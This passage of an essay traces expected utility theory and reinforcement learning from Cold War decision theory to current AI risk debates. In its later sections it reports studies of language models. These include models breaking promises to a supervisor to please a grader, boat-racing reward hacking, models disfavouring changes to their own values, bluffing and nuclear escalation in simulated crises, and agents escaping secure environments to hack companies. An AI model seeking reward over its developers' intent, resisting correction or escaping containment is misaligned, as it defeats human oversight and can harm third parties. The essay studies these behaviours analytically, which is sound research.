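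Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the owner never repairs, α = 0.1, and the program's current estimates are 50 for a good machine and 40 for a worn one. If the good machine earns 10 and wears out, the total is 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, so the estimate for a good machine falls from 50 to 49.6. If the machine stays good, the total is 55, and the estimate rises to 50.5. The two cases are equally likely, so on average the estimate rises slightly toward its true value of 50.9. The program can make these updates without being given the 50% chance of wear.

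This measures how good a policy is but doesn't choose one. In a 1989 Cambridge thesis, Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′) − Q(s, a)]

This is Bellman's equation with experience in place of known probabilities. In the machine example, the program's estimates approach 50.7 for repairing a worn machine and 49.6 for running it, so it chooses repair. It can learn this even while following a different policy, but it must keep trying every action, including bad ones, in every state. That is practical in a game, in a simulation, or with cheap machines that can be ruined. RAND's analysts could not have learned how to fight a nuclear war this way, so they had to calculate the odds beforehand.

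The idea of learning from reward has a separate source in psychology. Around 1900 Edward Thorndike put cats in boxes that opened with a latch or a loop of string. He concluded that animals tend to repeat actions followed by satisfaction. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn in proportion to their surprise. This explains why an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light later paired with the tone, since the food no longer surprises it. Temporal-difference learning extends the idea by measuring surprise from one moment to the next, using the quantity in square brackets in its formula.

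In the late 1970s, Sutton and Andrew Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts to explore the ideas of Harry Klopf, an Air Force researcher who thought AI had neglected the pursuit of pleasure and avoidance of pain. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), treats trial-and-error learning and optimal control, which includes Bellman's work, as separate traditions that came together in the 1980s. Reinforcement learning thus took the Bellman equation and its notion of a policy largely from RAND, and its idea of learning by trial and error from psychologists.

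### The reward hypothesis

Sutton later proposed what he called the reward hypothesis, a much stronger claim that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. If that is right, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

Bowling and colleagues worked out what someone's preferences must be like for this to be true. They considered preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries among histories. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms already guarantee a utility for every history. We could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. But this reward could depend on everything that happened before, so an agent might need a perfect memory to calculate it.

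Reinforcement learning usually assumes a simpler reward that depends only on the latest step. This requires a fifth axiom about delay. Suppose a step t comes before either of two futures, A and B. The axiom requires that t multiply the difference in value between the two futures by a factor γ(t), which depends on t alone. In terms of preferences, when γ(t) = 1, the agent must be indifferent between these two coin flips:

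- heads gives t and then A, tails gives B immediately
- heads gives t and then B, tails gives A immediately

If t is a day of work, A is a holiday and B is an ordinary weekend, the agent doesn't care whether it has to wait for the holiday or the weekend.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if expected utility represents them and the utility has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

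where t·h is the step t followed by the history h. The main part of the proof is short. Set the utility of an empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The fifth axiom requires that u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]. If A is h and B is the empty history, this becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the formula.

This has the same structure as Bellman's equation: a reward now plus a discounted value for the rest. The theorem therefore establishes an exact logical connection, though not a historical one, between von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and the standard goal of reinforcement learning. Bellman adopted averages by agreement, and Watkins had a working algorithm decades before anyone stated these conditions. The first of the papers that Bowling and colleagues build on dates from 2019. Researchers used the formula because it worked and was easy to compute, and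 the axioms came later as a justification.

The theorem also makes the reward hypothesis as controversial as the axioms. Bowling and colleagues consider the objection that people often violate the axioms, and reply that a person's goal is different from how they behave in pursuing it. This explains violations that are mistakes, but Allais and Ellsberg thought people could violate the axioms deliberately and for good reasons. On their view, some reasonable goals would not fit the formula.

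### Goals that reward cannot express

Some simple goals fail the fifth axiom. In an example adapted from a 2021 paper by David Abel and colleagues, a robot moves back and forth between two rooms and sounds a high or a low tone in each. Its owner wants the tones to differ and doesn't mind which room gets which. Suppose each tone in each room has its own reward. The owner's two preferred policies, high-low and low-high, together collect the same four rewards as high-high and low-low, so they can't both earn more than each of the other two. The problem disappears if the robot remembers its last tone, because the reward can then depend on whether the tone has changed.

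Memory also helps agents with some attitudes to risk. Suppose a coin toss gives an agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to add 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what the coin gave always gives a total of 1, with no variance. An agent that judges plans by their average total, minus more than 2 for each unit of variance, prefers the second plan, but it has to remember the coin toss to carry it out.

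Limits on average risk cause a deeper problem because they violate independence. Suppose a company wants the highest profit with at most a 1% chance of an accident:

| Plan | Profit | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1% |
| B | 10 | 2% |
| C | 0 | 0% |

The company prefers A to B, because B is over the limit. If the company instead chooses between two coin flips, one between A and C and the other between B and C, the first has an average profit of 2.5, and the second has an average profit of 5 and a 1% chance of an accident. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers the second. No utility function represents a limit of this kind, though many engineers would consider it sensible.

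In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared seventeen ways to specify a goal. The most expressive can rank policies in any order, but the researchers suspect that nobody can optimize them in general. Among the more practical methods, several can express goals that the others cannot. The researchers found no method that was both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques, which helps explain why ordinary reward remains common despite its limits.

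Another response is to use more than one number. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity axiom and keep the other three. An agent's rewards are then lists of numbers, which it compares in order, so the second number matters only if the first ones are equal. Melvin Hausner had worked out the basic theory by 1954 in a RAND report, and much of the original single-number theory also came from RAND.

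Shakerinava and colleagues show that a single bad outcome requires a second number if the agent would not accept any chance of it, however small, in exchange for anything else. The agent first maximizes the probability of avoiding this outcome, then maximizes ordinary reward among the safest options. Such an agent still has a best policy that works from every starting state and doesn't need to randomize, which isn't generally true of agents with limits on average risk. The researchers suggest that the first number could represent keeping an AI system inside a secure test environment.

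Ranking safety above reward is difficult in practice because almost every action slightly changes the probability of disaster. An agent that is 99.9% safe with a reward of 1 would refuse a reward of a million if accepting it lowered its safety to 99.8999%. Safety would settle nearly every choice, and the agent might do hardly anything useful. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that ranked rewards suit only goals that nobody would trade against each other, and that such goals may be uncommon. Designers could treat tiny differences in risk as ties, but they would have to decide how small a difference must be to count as one.

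### AIXI

Reinforcement learning dropped the known model to make learning practical. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter instead asked what an agent with unlimited computing power should do in an unknown world. His answer, AIXI, considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It discards programs that contradict its observations, then plans ahead using Bellman's approach and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

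AIXI uses its whole history, so it doesn't have to assume that the latest observation contains everything relevant. It also doesn't need a list of possible states, because its programs cover every world that a computer could simulate. But the designer still has to choose a programming language, which determines which programs are short, so AIXI may not fully escape Savage's small worlds. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice can make AIXI stick to a poor policy indefinitely, by giving too much weight to worlds where any deviation is punished forever. No computer can run AIXI, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce an output.

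Hutter's agent, AIXI, is the clearest example in AI of a utility maximizer, and several writers on AI risk have reasoned from it. But like Bellman's method, it takes the reward as given. If AIXI found a way to control its own reward signal, it would expect more reward from doing so, whatever its designers had meant the signal to measure.

### Reward and language models

Training a language model to predict the next word involves no reward of Bellman's kind. But many companies then use reinforcement learning to make the model's answers more helpful. People's judgments of an answer are hard to write as a formula, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. Subramani and colleagues mention an early example from 2017, in which Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips by having people choose the better of two short clips, for many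 pairs of clips.

A common version assumes that if the reward model gives answers A and B scores of r(A) and r(B), people will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is about 73%. Training first adjusts the scores to fit people's actual choices. It then changes the language model to produce answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

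The reward model's scores are always complete and transitive, even if the judgments it learned from were not. Suppose three raters rank three answers as the three company directors ranked their plans, so that the majority's preferences form a cycle. The scores that best fit these choices are all equal, so the reward model treats the answers as equally good. This tie results from the designers' decision to give each answer a single score, not from agreement among the raters.

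For mathematics and programming, developers can often use a more exact reward, such as 1 if an answer is correct or a program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. One widely used method, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model answer the same question several times. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes the two answers that scored above it more likely and the other six less likely. This method doesn't use Bellman's equation or estimate the value of a half-finished answer.

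Only Bellman's idea of a policy, a rule for acting in every situation, still applies here. A language model has such a rule because it gives a probability for each possible next word in any text. It doesn't have to calculate rewards to follow the rule, and its users normally give it none. Developers maximize expected reward during training, but whether the finished model also tries to maximize something has to be judged from its behavior.

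## Do today's AI systems behave like the model?

A language model whose choices fit a utility function may be pursuing a goal, or it may be imitating its training text, which is full of opinions about which outcomes are good and advice on what a clever strategist would do. Researchers have tested recent models for consistent preferences, strategic behavior in simulated crises and attention to reward. Some of these tests distinguish between these explanations much better than others.

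### Choosing between pairs of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer.

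A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². They chose these numbers to fit the answers as well as possible, using the formula

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles.

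This is good evidence that large models rank outcomes in a stable way, but a trivial rule can also produce a stable ranking. A program that always picked the description that came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would describe its choices perfectly.

Two further tests come closer to the full theory. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility that models assigned to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of the prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, even when the question described an uncertain event, such as an election, without giving odds. They also described situations that could lead to a good or a bad ending. If one situation leads to the good ending 70% of the time and another 20%, and the endings are worth 1 and 0, the situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models fitted this pattern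 better. The fit disappeared when they put unrealistic probabilities into the calculation, so the method did not guarantee it.

Some of the measured consistency depends on how the researchers asked. They showed each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked "A" would count as indifferent. That is a reasonable way to find an average preference, but a model at work usually sees a question in only one order. The type of question also matters. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favoring any country if asked directly. When models could answer freely, for instance about which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time, whereas a utility maximizer would always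 name it.

The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. In larger models the probes did almost as well as the utilities fitted to the choices, so these models carry information about how good an outcome is. But a model would need that information just to continue a story about someone who receives a parrot. A probe alone can't show that the model uses it to choose.

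The preferences look as if they were learned from human writing. More capable models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. GPT-4o also discounted the future as people tend to, along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent values a sum n months away at the sum divided by 1 + 0.1n, and can have $1,000 now or $1,500 in six months. The $1,500 is worth about $938 today, so the agent takes the $1,000. If both payments are delayed by a year, the larger is worth about $536 and the smaller about $455, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger one. This reversal breaks Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, which allows a delay to shrink the difference in value between two futures but not to reverse which one the agent prefers. Hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better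 than smaller ones, so the larger models were less like the standard reinforcement learning agent in this respect. The researchers left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve.

The evidence for Omohundro's drives was mixed. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, as one would expect from his proposed drive to protect one's goals. But they were also more averse to gaining power by coercion. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the first result does not mean current models actively resist changes to their values.

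### Gambles

Economists often draw gambles with three possible prizes as points in a triangle, named partly after Jacob Marschak of the Cowles Commission. A point's position gives the chances of the best and worst prizes. Expected utility theory requires the lines that join equally good gambles to be straight and parallel. In both of Allais's choices, moving from the safer option to the riskier one adds 1 percentage point to the chance of nothing and 10 points to the chance of 5 million. The two moves have the same direction, so if the lines are parallel, either both moves are improvements or neither is.

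*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) maps the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, in such a triangle. Neither expected utility theory nor a later version of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory matched the pattern. The comparison was qualitative and used a single setting of prospect theory's parameters, so another setting might fit better. The result is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that smaller models followed expected utility less closely.

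Famous problems are awkward tests for language models because the standard answers are probably in their training data. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) examines this problem using the St. Petersburg game. In one version, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the average payout, which is therefore infinite, but people will pay only a modest sum to play. A model that also bids a modest sum may have weighed the risk or copied the usual human answer.

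To find out, researchers can change the game and check whether the bids change sensibly. If the casino stops after ten tosses, for example, the average payout is exactly $10, so caution can't explain a model's bid of $20. Allais's and Ellsberg's problems need to be changed too, because a model that makes Allais's choices with his original numbers might be repeating a textbook, and so might one that corrects itself as Savage did.

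### Simulated nuclear crises

RAND's analysts studied nuclear crises with human players, and Payne (2026) studied them with language models in *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at once. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The thirty available actions, adapted from Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder", ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

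Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself. The percentages below therefore move in steps of about 7 points:

| Model | Nuclear signaling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 32 of the 42 plays. Both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, which includes alerts and threats as well as use, in 95% of games. Strategic war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to represent accidents. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession.

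GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons and won far more often in games with a deadline. Its use of the weapons rose from 17% to 100%, and its win rate from 0% to 75%.

An obvious objection is that the scenarios supplied the Cold War logic. A model playing a leader has little reason to hesitate if it accepts a premise in the prompt that hesitation means annihilation. Payne's rivals were loosely based on the Cold War powers, and some scenarios involved fear of a first strike or a threat to the regime's survival. If a player values a win at 1 and every other outcome, including a ruinous war, at 0, it should escalate before a deadline at which it expects to lose, even for a 5% chance of winning. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from the particular scenarios they came with. In an earlier study that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that language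 models were more aggressive than national security experts and highly susceptible to how a scenario was framed.

The objection explains much of the violence but not the differences between models. Claude repeatedly threatened strategic attack but never launched one, while Gemini launched one by the fourth turn. The models also refused to make even small concessions in games without deadlines, though the format may still be partly responsible. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in RAND's political game, which had no fixed list of moves, but that may also be because its players were specialists.

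These games are weak evidence that the models have utility functions of their own. A utility function that counted only winning can't explain GPT-5.2's play, since it played passively and lost in the games without deadlines. One that also counted bloodshed might fit its play both with and without deadlines, but we would be choosing that function after seeing the results. The games do show that a model can keep track of a goal given in a prompt and plan around an opponent.

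They also contain signs of imitation. Gemini used the phrase "the rationality of irrationality", which comes from Cold War strategy. Payne describes the models' deception as spontaneous, but the procedure asked for a signal and an action separately and had the models rate each other's credibility, which made bluffing an obvious option. Someone could test for imitation by giving models the same payoffs in a dispute between two companies, without the vocabulary of deterrence. If they escalated just as often, imitation of strategic writing would be a less likely explanation.

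### Siding with the grader

Experiments on reward offer better evidence of a goal because researchers can change what a model believes will be rewarded and see whether its behavior changes to match. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model that tries to get a high score and one that tries to do what its developers intend will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

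Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, pulled the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on invented documents with opposite messages. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The results were:

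| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model loyal to OpenAI's leadership would show the opposite pattern, and one that ignored both authorities would break the promise equally often in both cases. The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward, and its written reasoning often made this choice explicit.

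Højmark and colleagues trained these beliefs into the models because a model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. When they tried stating the preference in the prompt for GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, it recognized the test and submitted the code that users were supposed to prefer.

They also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the authorities disagreed about style, such as whether to use double quotes. On average, later versions sided more with the grader. Training made much less difference when the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities, so getting better at absorbing documents cannot alone explain the shift toward the grader. This control also counts against the explanation that the models were imitating the documents, since the documents came in matched pairs and copying them would not favor the grader.

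The size of the trend varied between evaluations, and the tested versions were not finished products. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The method also can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

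In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), who worked on the o3 experiment, distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model gets high reward by doing something its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what would be rewarded and acts on that. A well-known program that played a boat-racing game reward-hacked by spinning in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of reward. A utility function could describe its behavior, although the program did not represent maximizing that function as a goal. By contrast, a model that decides not to cheat on a test because the grader might notice is seeking reward while behaving as intended.

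Højmark and colleagues found that beliefs about the grader shifted the behavior of the ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version that had been trained to cheat.

So the late o3 version represented a goal and acted on it, at least in these coding tasks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent also maximizes an expected value. The promise experiment didn't test whether the model does this, because the model never had to choose between a small chance of a large reward and a large chance of a small one.

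### Why training might produce reward-seeking

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Most arguments about these pressures are still qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers test them against measurements.

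A trait can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers involve thinking about the grader, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If training doubles the weight of every correct answer, the answers that involve the grader will have a weight of 64 out of 148, and their share will rise from 40% to about 43%. Biologists use the Price equation to describe this kind of change:

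change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait with fitness / average fitness

Here fitness is the weight that training gives an answer, and the equation gives 0.048/1.48, or about 3 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation in which a trait absent from the reward function rose when it was positively correlated with reward and fell when it was negatively correlated. A trait that none of the answers displayed could not spread.

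More varied training might also favor reward-seeking, because a habit that works in only one environment gains nothing from training in another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reward-seeking starts with a millionth of the weight of each such habit, and that a strategy's weight grows by 1% at every training step where it applies. After 2,000 steps in a single environment, both have grown by the same factor, so reward-seeking is still negligible. If the 2,000 steps are divided evenly among ten environments, each habit grows only about sevenfold, while reward-seeking grows at every step and ends up with about 60 times the weight of any one habit. *Physics of RL* explores this hypothesis in a toy model, where enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first.

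In these models, reward-seeking succeeds across environments, but a real network might instead learn to do what its developers intend, which would also succeed wherever the grader is accurate. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, by the LessWrong user vigji (2026), is the one attempt to repeat the o3 result on an open model. It compared versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not make a model seek reward. A more direct test of the hypothesis about variety would train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on ten environments and others on a thousand, and then measure how strongly each favors what its grader rewards over what its developers intend.

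## Which blind spots passed into thinking about AI risk?

Many writers on AI risk developed their arguments with a utility maximizer in mind, even if real AI systems resemble one only loosely. Critics say the Cold War theory behind this agent has five blind spots: it takes the goal as given, assumes that someone can list every possible state and its odds, treats other parties as adversaries, pictures a single agent with no institutions around it, and does not require that agent to understand anything. A blind spot can have passed into thinking about AI risk only if the Cold War analysts had it and writers on AI risk repeat it. Even then, it may not weaken their arguments.

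### Taking the goal as given

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory starts from preferences and does not cover where they come from. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues give the fullest account of what this leaves out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They think most of the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act according to people's values, treats those values as a set of preferences to satisfy. In their view, preferences come from reasons. Someone who wants to be helpful and honest has to work out what would be helpful in a particular case, and perhaps weigh that against honesty, before having a preference. A utility function records the preference without the reasons, so it is a poor guide to what the person would want in a new situation.

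Preferences are also hard to infer from behavior. Researchers often assume that people choose an option with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably they pick the better one. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. This is equally consistent with a person with β = 1 who values tea one unit more than coffee and a person with β = −1 who values coffee one unit more and tends to choose whatever they like less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out such readings. Researchers have to assume that people are roughly sensible, because choice data cannot establish it.

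*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form some of their preferences while interacting with an AI system. If we judge the system only by whether it satisfies people's preferences, we can't tell whether it respected what they wanted or changed it.

None of this refutes the argument for AI risk, which begins with people giving a machine an objective that leaves out something they value. The risk writers' main worry is the choice of goals, which the economists set aside. Bostrom, for example, treats the separation of intelligence from goals as a danger.

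The omission does more damage to some of the proposed remedies. Russell's robot is uncertain what its owner Harriet prefers, but it assumes that she has a preference to discover. If she makes up her mind only while discussing the plan with the robot, the robot could get her approval by talking her into it.

### Values with no exchange rate

A utility function also requires a complete ranking. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) argues that this makes AI agents unable to recognize a kind of hard choice that people recognize. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, had to decide whether to join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Neither option seemed better to him. They were not equally good either, because a slightly better chance of helping the war effort would have broken a tie, but it would not have settled his choice. Philosophers call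 such options incommensurable. The oil company's owner was in the same position when she couldn't rank drilling against either $1,000 or $900.

Engineers usually handle several objectives by adding them up with weights. A self-driving car's planner, for instance, combines safety, comfort and progress into one score, using weights that engineers have tuned in test scenarios. The score ranks every pair of options, so no choice can be hard. Engineers can instead have the system list every option that can't be improved on one objective without losing on another. But this list can't separate hard choices from easy ones. It would include both preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake, because each is better than the other on at least one objective.

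The list can still be useful if people make the final choice, though they can't do this for a self-driving car in traffic. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues that simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. One rule ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor. The researchers compared the rules on deaths, transport distance and fairness between regions, and left policymakers to choose among those that no other rule beat on every measure.

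Wang suggests giving an agent several reward functions with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when they disagree. Suppose, with invented scores, that Lisbon gets 8 for low cost and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona gets 5 and 8. Lisbon wins by 6.4 to 6.2 if cost counts for 60%, but Barcelona wins by 6.5 to 6 if it counts for 50%. The two functions still disagree if Lisbon's cost score rises to 8.5, so the agent isn't treating the cities as equal. If the score rises to 9.5, both functions favor Lisbon, and the agent prefers it.

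Recognizing a hard choice doesn't resolve it. People sometimes resolve one by reconsidering what they care about, but Wang knows of no technology that would let an AI agent do the same. Giving agents this human ability could increase the risk, because they might revise their objectives in ways their designers never wanted.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards for its social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Wang replies that these standards can conflict, with no set rate for trading one off against another. That is true, but people who negotiate standards can at least discuss such conflicts and decide who should settle them. Wang also accepts that the argument about weighted scores may not apply to language models, which don't calculate such a score when they answer. The argument therefore applies better to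 the planner in a self-driving car than to the systems that most worry writers on AI risk today.

### Listing every state and its odds

Savage openly restricted his theory to small worlds, where an agent can plan for every contingency in advance, so the charge applies more to those who ignored the restriction than to him. Naudé sees the restriction as a reason for calm about AI. He argues that the narrow AI systems of 2023, among which he counts chatbots and search engines, relied on expected utility and could not deal with situations they had not planned for. They were therefore confined to small worlds, where concerns about alignment "may lose urgency", and he would rather call the remaining problems safety issues. He thought the alignment problem would arise only if AI began to improve itself recursively, which it could not then do.

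This is a fair description of a program that sorts images. But Naudé infers where machines will act from where their method is justified, and nothing keeps a machine inside the world its designers had in mind. An oil company can still follow its drilling calculation if its geologist has missed a fault in the rock, though the calculation is then less reliable. Developers at OpenAI and Anthropic tried to confine their agents to small worlds, but *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 agents reached the internet from these supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

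A better objection, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that exact maximization often takes too much computation. For example, someone might prefer road networks on which a salesperson can visit every town within a certain distance, but checking whether a large network qualifies can be impractical. For a large class of utility functions, no agent can satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time while maximizing exactly. This counts against the prediction that advanced AI will be perfectly consistent.

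It is less reassuring about an AI that maximizes approximately. Naudé gives a formula for an agent that finds it costly to change its habits. The agent maximizes

(1 − c) × expected utility − c × D

where c is between 0 and 1, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far its choice probabilities have moved from where they started. Suppose it starts out choosing evenly between two actions worth 1 and 0. With c = 0.5, it ends up choosing the better one about 73% of the time, and with c = 0.2, about 98%. Limited computation makes this agent less reliable but does not change what it is aiming at. If its utility leaves out something people value, it will still tend to sacrifice it. Naudé himself expects AI to face fewer limits than people and to unlearn its biases, which would bring it closer to the economists' rational agent.

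Some formal models of risky AI adopted this assumption. Hibbard's agent, for example, needs a probability for every observation that could follow every action. The informal argument for AI risk doesn't need such a list, and it is stronger without the assumption, because designers are more likely to leave something important out of a machine's objective if nobody can foresee every situation the machine will meet.

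### Treating others as adversaries

Amadae argues that game theory spread a model of action best suited to antagonistic encounters. That description fits zero-sum games, but Schelling's players want to cooperate when they try to agree on how to divide $100 without talking. The basic argument for AI risk doesn't require hostility either. The machine that sends all the water to the factory harms the town without being hostile to it. Wiener warned about machines with the wrong purpose even though he had criticized von Neumann's model of players as ruthless.

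The charge has more force against writing about countries that race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Early models of the race stressed competitive pressure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes how later writers came to see it as a trust dilemma instead. In this example with invented payoffs, the numbers are what one country gets:

| | Other country holds back | Other country races |
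|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner may lose control of what it builds. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. If racing alone were worth 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and both countries would race. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result by assuming that a country that waits does nothing to make a catastrophe less likely. The harm then counts equally against waiting and going ahead, so its size doesn't affect the decision. Game theory can thus support restraint or a race, depending on the assumptions about the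 danger and the rival.

Writers on deterrence have borrowed openly from the Cold War. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They compare this to mutual assured destruction. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, objects that the comparison is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas their plan depends on a standing threat to strike first. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, had already told earlier critics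 that the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid. They base their case on features of AI, such as enormous data centers that are hard to hide underground, and compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Mazarr seems right about the history, but the plan could still work for unrelated reasons. The dispute is about how states would behave and does not affect the argument that a machine with the wrong goal would resist correction.

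### A single agent with no institutions

Only part of the Cold War tradition left out other actors and institutions. Savage's decision maker acts alone, but game theorists studied coalitions and Simon studied organizations. The same omission is easy to find in the early literature on AI risk. Omohundro's chess robot has no owner who might go to court and no rival robots. Hibbard's Omniscience is a company, but no regulator or competitor constrains it.

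Naudé shows what economists could add. When someone uses an AI system, at least three parties may have different interests: the user, the system and the company that provides it. Their behavior depends on the rules they work under as well as on their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also prefer many systems, each held to standards that suit its work, to one powerful system aligned with all of humanity's preferences.

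This correction changes the risk argument more than the others do. Courts, competitors and other AI systems might stop a machine that its owner could not stop alone. But institutions can also increase the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose control as institutions hand decisions to AI, without any one system seizing power.

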